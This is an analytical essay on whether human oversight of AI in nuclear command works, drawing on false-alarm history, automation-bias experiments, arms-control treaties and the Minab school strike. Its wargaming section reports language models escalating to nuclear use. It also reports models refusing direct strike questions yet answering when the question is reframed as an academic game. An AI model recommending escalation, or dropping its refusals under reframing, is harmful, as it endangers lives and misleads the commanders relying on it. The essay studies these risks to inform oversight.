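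For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. Radar operators can see a drone approaching an early-warning station whatever software it uses, so a state can check compliance with a rule that keeps drones away without inspecting their code. But the victim can respond only after someone has broken the rule. Responding late may be tolerable when a drone strays too close to a radar, but not when a state launches a nuclear weapon.

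## Does keeping a human in the loop prevent the errors it is meant to prevent?

Nearly every pledge on AI and nuclear weapons depends on people catching a machine's mistakes. Proof that a person makes every nuclear decision would therefore mean little if that person always agreed with the software. People have caught such mistakes several times, but they have also trusted machines that were wrong and ignored machines that were right.

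### False alarms that people caught

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. The ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, found nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

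Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions, and he thought a colleague with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. Passing it on might not have led to war, because the General Staff could still have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet leaders were unusually nervous, and their air force had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

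The American alarms had more mundane causes. The training tape set off the 1979 alarm, and the faulty computer chip set off the one in June 1980. The chip corrupted the messages that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to test the lines. Each message had zeros where the number of incoming missiles would go, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically in a way that didn't fit an attack, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensor sites reported no missiles, as in 1979.

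In each case, someone had information that the faulty display lacked. Petrov knew what a first strike ought to look like, and the Americans could telephone a radar station.

Human operators don't always catch an automated system's errors, and they sometimes override a system that is right. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

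### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day. The sensors detect 99% of attacks, and they raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, operators should expect about 100 false alarms and one real one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

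That is about 1%. A frightened leader who hears that the system detects 99% of attacks could easily conclude that its alarms are 99% reliable.

Petrov reasoned roughly this way. He thought a surprise attack with five missiles was so unlikely that he did not believe one alarm from a new system. But the low starting probability protects people mainly in quiet times. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, the same alarm from the same sensors has a 91% chance of being real. An officer therefore has much less reason to doubt a false alarm during a crisis, when a mistaken launch is most likely.

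A second, independent sensor makes warnings much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first, then when both sound an alarm on an ordinary day, the attack is real about 91% of the time. If one AI model interprets both feeds and repeats half of its false alarms from the first feed on the second, the figure drops to about 2%.

An officer who checks the alarms is another source of evidence. Suppose a proper check exposes 90% of false alarms and dismisses 5% of real ones. But the officer passes some alarms on without checking them, just because the software raised them.

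| Alarms the officer passes on unchecked | False alarms that get through, out of 100 | Chance that an alarm reaching the president is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.6% |
| Half | 55 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 82 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 95.5 | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, every alarm still needs the officer's authorisation, so a human is in the loop. But the officer stops fewer than five false alarms in 100, and the president learns almost nothing from the officer's approval.

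An officer who sat through 100 false alarms for every real one would probably not trust the system blindly and would be more likely to start ignoring it, which is also dangerous. Blind trust is a bigger risk when the software is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors from blind trust when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

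Suppose AI cut false alarms to one day in a million. An alarm would then be real about 91% of the time even in peacetime, and officers would have good reason to trust it. They might let nearly every false alarm through, but there would be only about one in a million days. The older system, with an officer who checked everything, would let through about 100 in that time. Better software could therefore easily be worth some loss of human vigilance. But it would be hard to know that the software is that good, because a million days is more than 2,700 years.

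### What experiments on people have found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

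In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the suggestion was correct. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. This is plausible, and it suggests that a short training course could make officers' judgment worse. But the main measure was how often people switched, which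 includes switches to correct answers as well as to wrong ones.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked at errors directly. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

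| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the same easy rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also judged the source sensibly, switching nearly twice as often when the survey described it as well tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public's practice scores were barely better than chance, so some people may have followed the AI because they didn't know the answer. However, adjusting for practice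 scores did not remove the gap between the two groups.

Kahn and colleagues describe the last row as "algorithm aversion", meaning an unjustified refusal to take a machine's advice. The figure is probably much less alarming than it looks, because the number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. It seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

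The 8.3% figure is encouraging for a targeting desk but less so for a warning centre, where a single error could matter more than all the correct answers. The test also made it easier for people to use their own judgement than a real warning centre would. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but an officer on duty would usually see the software's conclusion first. The machine's advice was also wrong about half the time, which no military would tolerate in a system it relied on, and participants who noticed would have learned to be careful.

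The experiment also did not test what happens when software fails to raise an alarm and the person therefore does nothing. Real command involves teams, rehearsed procedures and fear of causing a catastrophe, which could make people either more careful or more obedient. There appears to be no published experiment with officers on nuclear warning duty.

### What language models recommend in a crisis

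A person with the final say may still depend on options that software has written, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they choose. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran games of this kind in 2024 with models that are now obsolete. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at once. The game sometimes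 replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to full-scale nuclear war.

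GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of open-ended games and was so restrained that it lost them all. In games with a time limit, it used these weapons every time and won 75%. Peacetime tests without a deadline might therefore be a very misleading guide to what a similar model would advise a president who had six minutes to decide. However, Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

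The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In some scenarios, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that used nuclear weapons under these rules may simply have been playing to win, as a person might in a board game. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions, and that newer models may behave differently.

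Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Games of up to 40 turns | Single questions with fixed options |
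| Countries | Invented | Real |
| Nuclear use | Tactical weapons in 95% of games | Under 2% of answers about escalation |
| Nuclear threats | In every game | 8% to 22% of answers about escalation, depending on the model |
| Main weakness | Few games, and rules that reward escalation | No negotiation, and no human answers for comparison |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Still, the gap is large enough to show that neither figure measures how warlike the models are in general.

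The models also often gave different answers to the same prompt, which is more worrying for a commander. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An adviser who ran the model once would not know that a second run might have recommended talks. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that the countries' real doctrines differ too.

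A model's advice can also depend on the language and framing of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one of two countries had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused direct questions about launching a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A safety rule that depends on the wording of the question would offer little protection in a planning office.

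None of these games included a human who could reject the advice, so they can't show whether a model would change a leader's decision or whether the leader would notice that the advice was bad. A military would also give a model instructions, documents and tools, and the model might behave better or worse with them than without them. The games are most useful as a warning to test a model many times, with differently worded prompts, before relying on its ranking of the options.

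### The school in Minab

The clearest recent failure of human control in war involved conventional weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. It reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

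The role of AI is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, and that the Maven Smart System, targeting software supplied by Palantir, then recommended it as a target. They also said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

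Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

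The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to wait until after the November elections to release them, and noted that the administration had still not admitted responsibility.

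If Bloomberg's account is right, the person who gave final approval for the strike relied on the same wrong record as the software, so the approval could not correct the error. Armed forces can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had picked the wrong building using outdated maps and databases, and several human reviews missed the error.

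Maven may have reduced the amount of checking. The same investigation found that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier American unit of about 20 people that used Maven to match the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Most people in the larger cell probably did routine work, but some of them might have noticed a playground at a target site.

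The parallel with nuclear command is imperfect. The United States draws up its nuclear target lists long before a crisis, so there should be more time to find an old error. A warning of an incoming attack is closer to what Bloomberg describes, because a person has to approve a conclusion quickly using data that software has already interpreted. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is unclear how much of the error came from misplaced trust in Maven and how much from the bad record.

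### Could better software help people decide?

There is a strong case that AI could prevent some of these errors. Soviet engineers later reduced the risk of another alarm like Petrov's by comparing the satellites' data with data from a satellite in a different orbit. Software can make such comparisons far faster than an officer can. If it rejected a false alarm in one minute instead of five, the president might never have to consider a launch at all. Insisting on human judgement can also kill people, as the Vincennes case shows.

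But the benefit depends on what the software shows the officer. It helps most when the sensors conflict and it suggests an innocent explanation that the officer can check. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

A military could also have officers record their own judgement from the raw data before they see the software's, as the participants in the experiments did. Supervisors could test officers with simulated false alarms and count how many they catch. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A warning centre would have to keep such tests well away from live systems to avoid a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

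### Beyond the final say

Some specialists want to replace the promise of a human in the loop with a limit on risk. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features for reactors. In the 1970s they began to estimate how likely each chain of failures was, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states could agree on a similar ceiling for accidental launches, such as 1 in 10 million per year.

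To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which traces how an initial error could pass each safeguard in turn. Suppose that AI software invents a threat once every ten years. Automatic cross-checks miss it one time in 1,000, operators miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch one time in 100. The risk of an accidental launch by this route is then:

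0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

The risk is then 1 in 100 million per year, well below the limit. If the operators come to trust the software and miss 95% of its errors, the risk rises to about 1 in a million, roughly ten times the limit. The leader may also be more willing to launch because the operators have confirmed the warning. If a confirmed warning leads to a launch half the time, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 per year, even though a human is still in the loop.

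This approach helps by making a government ask how well its people actually perform. But nobody knows the real numbers, and a ministry could choose ones that show it has met the target. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, though an event tree is probably better for finding the weakest safeguard than for proving that a system is safe to one part in 10 million.

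Other proposals concern what the person needs in order to judge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers the term "meaningful human control" to "human in the loop" because it draws attention to what the person is supposed to do. It also argues that decisions on nuclear use require wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people without a real fear of nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make them. A design standard can't easily capture these qualities, but the need for them is a good reason not to reduce the leader's role to approving a ranked list.

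The same article notes that a state could remove much of the time pressure by changing its forces. It discusses, without recommending, the retirement of silo-based missiles, which would give a state less reason to launch on warning. Officers could then telephone the radar stations, compare their answers and, if the stations still disagreed, wait to see whether any missiles landed.

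## What would a binding agreement add, and why is there none?

A government that retired its silo-based missiles could build new ones a few years later without telling anyone. A treaty could require it to give advance notice and let its rivals inspect the silos. The United States and Russia had rights like these under New START, but no treaty has let one state examine how another decides whether to fire.

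### What ended with New START

The treaty was about 17 pages long, and its protocol, which explained what to count and how to check it, was about 165. One rule counted each bomber as a single warhead, although some could carry as many as 20. This count was inaccurate, but both governments had accepted it, so neither could later call a fully loaded bomber a violation. The promises on human control have no such rules, and each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

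New START also gave each side duties towards the other.

| Duty | What it involved | Record | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Up to 18 a year by each side | 328 in total | Both sides paused them in March 2020 and never resumed |
| Data exchanges | Numbers, types and locations of missiles, launchers and bombers, twice a year | Last full exchange in September 2022 | Both sides stopped in early 2023 |
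| Notifications | Reports of changes, such as a missile leaving its base | More than 25,000, or about 2,000 a year | Russia stopped in early 2023 and the United States that June |
| Consultative commission | Private meetings, normally twice a year | 19 sessions | The two sides held none after 2021 |

An American team inspecting a missile base gave 32 hours' notice before landing in Russia and named the base only after arriving. The base then had to stop moving its missiles. Russian officers told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and its crew removed the nose cone. Covers hid the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

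One missile is a small sample, but each side could make up to ten visits of this kind a year. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and all ten visits went to missile and submarine bases, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Over two years, it would have been 88%. These visits are the hardest part of the system to replace because satellites can't see under a nose cone.

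The commission gave the two governments a place to raise complaints. Russia argued there for years that the United States had not properly converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes to non-nuclear use. The United States disagreed, but the dispute didn't stop the inspections. A similar body for nuclear command would let a Russian officer ask why American operators had stopped validating missile warnings. The Americans would be obliged to attend and answer, though their answer might be poor.

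Either side could leave New START on three months' notice if it explained which "extraordinary events" had threatened its supreme interests. Joining was much harder. The US Senate took eight months to approve the treaty, by 71 votes to 26, and the Obama administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex to help win the votes. The vote put those 71 senators on record in support of the limits, whereas nobody in Congress has voted for the human-in-the-loop pledge in the 2022 posture review.

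### Why governments often prefer informality

In a 1991 article, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson found that states often settle important matters without a treaty because they want to act quickly, avoid ratification, remain able to change the terms, or avoid making a public promise. One of his cases is the end of the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. He insisted on secrecy, and a few days later he handed back a Soviet letter that put the bargain in writing. The United States had removed its missiles by the following April.

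A treaty would have required the consent of Turkey and the Senate during a week when war seemed possible. Secrecy is also useful in nuclear command, where an American general might tell a Chinese counterpart how many people check a warning but would not want to publish the number. But a secret promise has no outside witnesses. Khrushchev could not show anyone what he had won, and a later president might not even know what a predecessor had promised.

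Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat legal form as a matter of degree. An agreement is "hard" if it is legally binding, is precise, and gives someone the authority to interpret it. It becomes softer as any of these weakens. New START was binding and very precise, but it had no court to interpret it, only a commission of the two parties. The statement Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is soft in all three respects.

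Abbott and Snidal think hard law makes promises more believable and reduces later disputes. It is also harder to negotiate and limits states' freedom more, which governments mind most on security. Soft law has an advantage when nobody knows how a technology will develop, because states can learn before they commit. If negotiators had defined "high-risk AI" in 2019, they would probably have overlooked language models.

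This is a good argument against writing a detailed list of forbidden software into a treaty. It is weaker against treaties in general, since New START's commission could make technical changes to the protocol without going back to the Senate. Waiting is also risky. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, told Reuters in March 2026 that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited, ThePrint reported.

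### Do treaties change what states do?

States keep most of their treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this is weak evidence of the treaties' effect, because most require states to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, states are more tempted to cheat, and preventing it takes a harsher punishment. Perfect compliance may therefore mean that a treaty required almost no change in what states did.

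The best-known test of this argument comes from economics. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a legal duty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries imposed fewer restrictions if they had accepted the duty. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the countries that accepted it were mostly those already likely to comply. After adjusting for this, she found a much smaller effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, and still found that accepting it reduced restrictions.

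An invented example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose 60 of 100 states already want officers to validate every missile warning, and the other 40 don't much care. A treaty requires validation, and 50 of the willing states and five of the others join. The treaty doesn't change any state's behavior, so 95% of the willing states and 50% of the others validate warnings, among members and non-members alike.

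| | Willing states | Other states | Share that validate warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Stayed out | 10 | 35 | 60% |

An analyst who compared the two rows would find a gap of 31 percentage points and might credit the treaty with all of it.

Research on weapons and war is somewhat more favorable to treaties. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to account for states' earlier preferences and still found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. James Morrow (2007) studied how armies behaved in twentieth-century wars and found that each side's restraint depended more closely on the other's when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification seems to help because each side then knows what the other will treat as a breach. It would help less in nuclear command, where a breach may stay hidden.

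A treaty that required only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons would be a clear case of what Downs and colleagues describe. Every party would probably comply, because none is known to want a machine to make that decision. A rule against using language models to assess warnings would demand more, because some militaries want to use them that way. It could change behaviour, but states would have more reason to break it.

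### How durable treaties have been

| Treaty | In force | What happened | Notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew | Six months | It wanted defences against attacks by terrorists and smaller hostile states |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew | Six months | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
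| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in February 2023 | None | The United States was seeking Russia's defeat and helping Ukraine attack bomber bases |

The ABM and INF treaties lasted about 30 years each, much longer than the 1958 pause in nuclear testing or the observance of SALT II. But Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons has lasted 35 years without a treaty. All three treaties ran into trouble when one party decided it was losing more than it gained, which is also how most informal restraints have ended.

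Ratification did little to prevent these exits. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty but does not specify how to leave one, and presidents have withdrawn on their own authority. Members of Congress who sued over the ABM withdrawal lost in court. A president might therefore be able to withdraw alone from a treaty on nuclear command that had needed as many as 67 Senate votes to approve.

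New START gave neither side the right to suspend it, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. The objection had no practical effect, because no court could order Russia to admit inspectors. Russia ended verification but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

The ABM and INF withdrawals came with six months' notice, but a state has no obligation to give notice before it removes a sentence from its doctrine. Leaving a treaty can also have consequences for the state that leaves. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had been signed but not fully ratified and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The United States thought leaving the ABM Treaty was worth losing the prospect of that ban.

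### A short pledge or a moratorium

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that national policies, which can change, were inadequate. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, to keeping human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would also build "firebreaks" into their command systems. Warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI would not choose targets, even after a nuclear war had begun. Each state would report regularly to a standing group of experts on how it used AI. In September Kimball added independent audits to the proposal.

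The physical separation is the most useful part of such an agreement, because an inspector could check wiring more easily than code. The promise to keep decisions under human control would be easier to get but would add less, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already endorsed such control on their own.

A short binding text has a forgotten precedent. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war. The agreement took effect on signature, did not go to the Senate and has no end date.

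Neither government had neural networks in mind in 1971, but the second promise would apply quite well to a warning model that someone had tampered with. The first is much weaker, because each side improves its safeguards only "as it deems necessary". Washington and Moscow could agree on how the old text applies to AI without starting a new treaty, and offer China the same terms. Such an understanding would not provide inspections, but it would give a duty officer a legal reason to call the other side.

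A moratorium would go further. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) recommends that the P5 quickly stop integrating high-risk AI models into nuclear command. Saltini worries most about large language models and proposes a scoring system to decide which models count as high-risk. For safer models, officials would discuss human control while experts worked on practical ways to ensure it. The US State Department funded the project behind the paper, which brought together experts from all five countries for confidential talks.

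The proposed moratorium suits a fast-changing technology because states could revise the scores or let it lapse. It also covers the warnings and options that reach a leader. But if each military scored its own software, it could give a low score to a model it wanted, and outsiders could not check the result. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have not announced such a moratorium.

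### The treaty on autonomous weapons

The third proposal has far more supporters, though it is only partly about nuclear risk. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

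An expert group has at least made progress on definitions. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), it provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. No part of the text is agreed until there is consensus on all of it. A treaty based on this description would have the same gap as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, since it could cover a drone that selects an early-warning radar as a target on its own, but not warning software.

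Supporters had hoped that negotiations would begin in 2026. In October a coalition of 50 states proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

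*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, including how the proposed mandate changed. Løvold is not a neutral witness, because he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
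| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
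| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States adopted the last version. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted firm rules gave way because they feared leaving with nothing (cited in Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

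A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty, although campaigners treated the loss of "negotiate" as a serious defeat. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The Geneva group doesn't know whether its text will become one, and any one government can prevent that.

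JURIST cites a campaign count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 130 that had expressed support at some point. The counts probably differ partly because backing a mandate during talks is a firmer commitment than supporting a treaty in principle.

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did that after similar deadlocks, but China, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt. Willing states could write a treaty on nuclear command in the same way, but it would bind only states without nuclear weapons.

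The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites a more encouraging case, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted under the same Geneva convention before the weapons had spread. The major powers could accept the ban partly because few of their officers thought they needed the lasers. The ICRC also counts the landmine treaty as a success, and the treaty has greatly reduced the use and trade of mines. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left it because they fear a Russian invasion.

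### What the opponents say

Most official objections to a binding agreement concern autonomous weapons, because governments have had to vote and speak on them. No nuclear-armed state appears to have proposed a draft treaty on AI in nuclear command, so none has had to explain why it would refuse one.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates argue that the laws of war already require human judgement, that fixed standards would hamper US forces against enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

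The claim that existing law is enough has some merit for a drone strike, where commanders must already distinguish civilians from soldiers. It hardly applies to a missile warning, because the laws of war restrict whom a state may attack but don't set rules for deciding whether it is under attack.

A more serious worry is that enemies would ignore the rules. A treaty would bind them too if they joined, but the United States would still need to catch them cheating. The best answer is to start with rules whose violations other states can see, such as keeping drones away from warning radars.

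The Lieber Institute's own article contains a counterexample on accountability. It describes reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person marked as a target by a system called Lavender, and that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Someone was accountable for each strike, but that did little to correct the list of targets.

The United States has also argued that a treaty would be premature. In 2023 a State Department spokesperson said that trying to negotiate binding rules while states disagreed so fundamentally "is likely to fail", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The spokesperson said the experts should first clarify how existing law applies, and could then "responsibly develop" a treaty. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it is less convincing now that the group has a provisional definition and the United States has asked for another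 five years on voluntary guidelines.

The Biden administration, like Trump's, wanted a "non-binding code of conduct", according to Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on Killer Robots*. In its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States said that the technology could help forces obey the law. That may well be true, but a treaty could allow such uses while banning others.

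Russia likewise says that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Yet it would not accept a negotiating mandate even when the draft mostly spelled out existing law. According to Løvold, its chief delegate said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. On nuclear arms, Russia has argued that it can't separate inspections from American support for Ukraine. The 1971 accident agreement is a reasonable counterexample, since Moscow signed it while arming North Vietnam against American troops.

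China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that the ban would forbid almost nothing. In its 2022 paper, it defined them as weapons that kill, need no human at any stage, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways people don't expect. Few militaries would buy a weapon they couldn't stop, even without a ban.

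On nuclear treaties, China says that the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first. It would rather have the five powers promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. The difference in arsenal size is a reasonable objection to equal limits on warheads, but it has little to do with a rule on human control, which would require the same of a country with 600 warheads as of one with 5,000.

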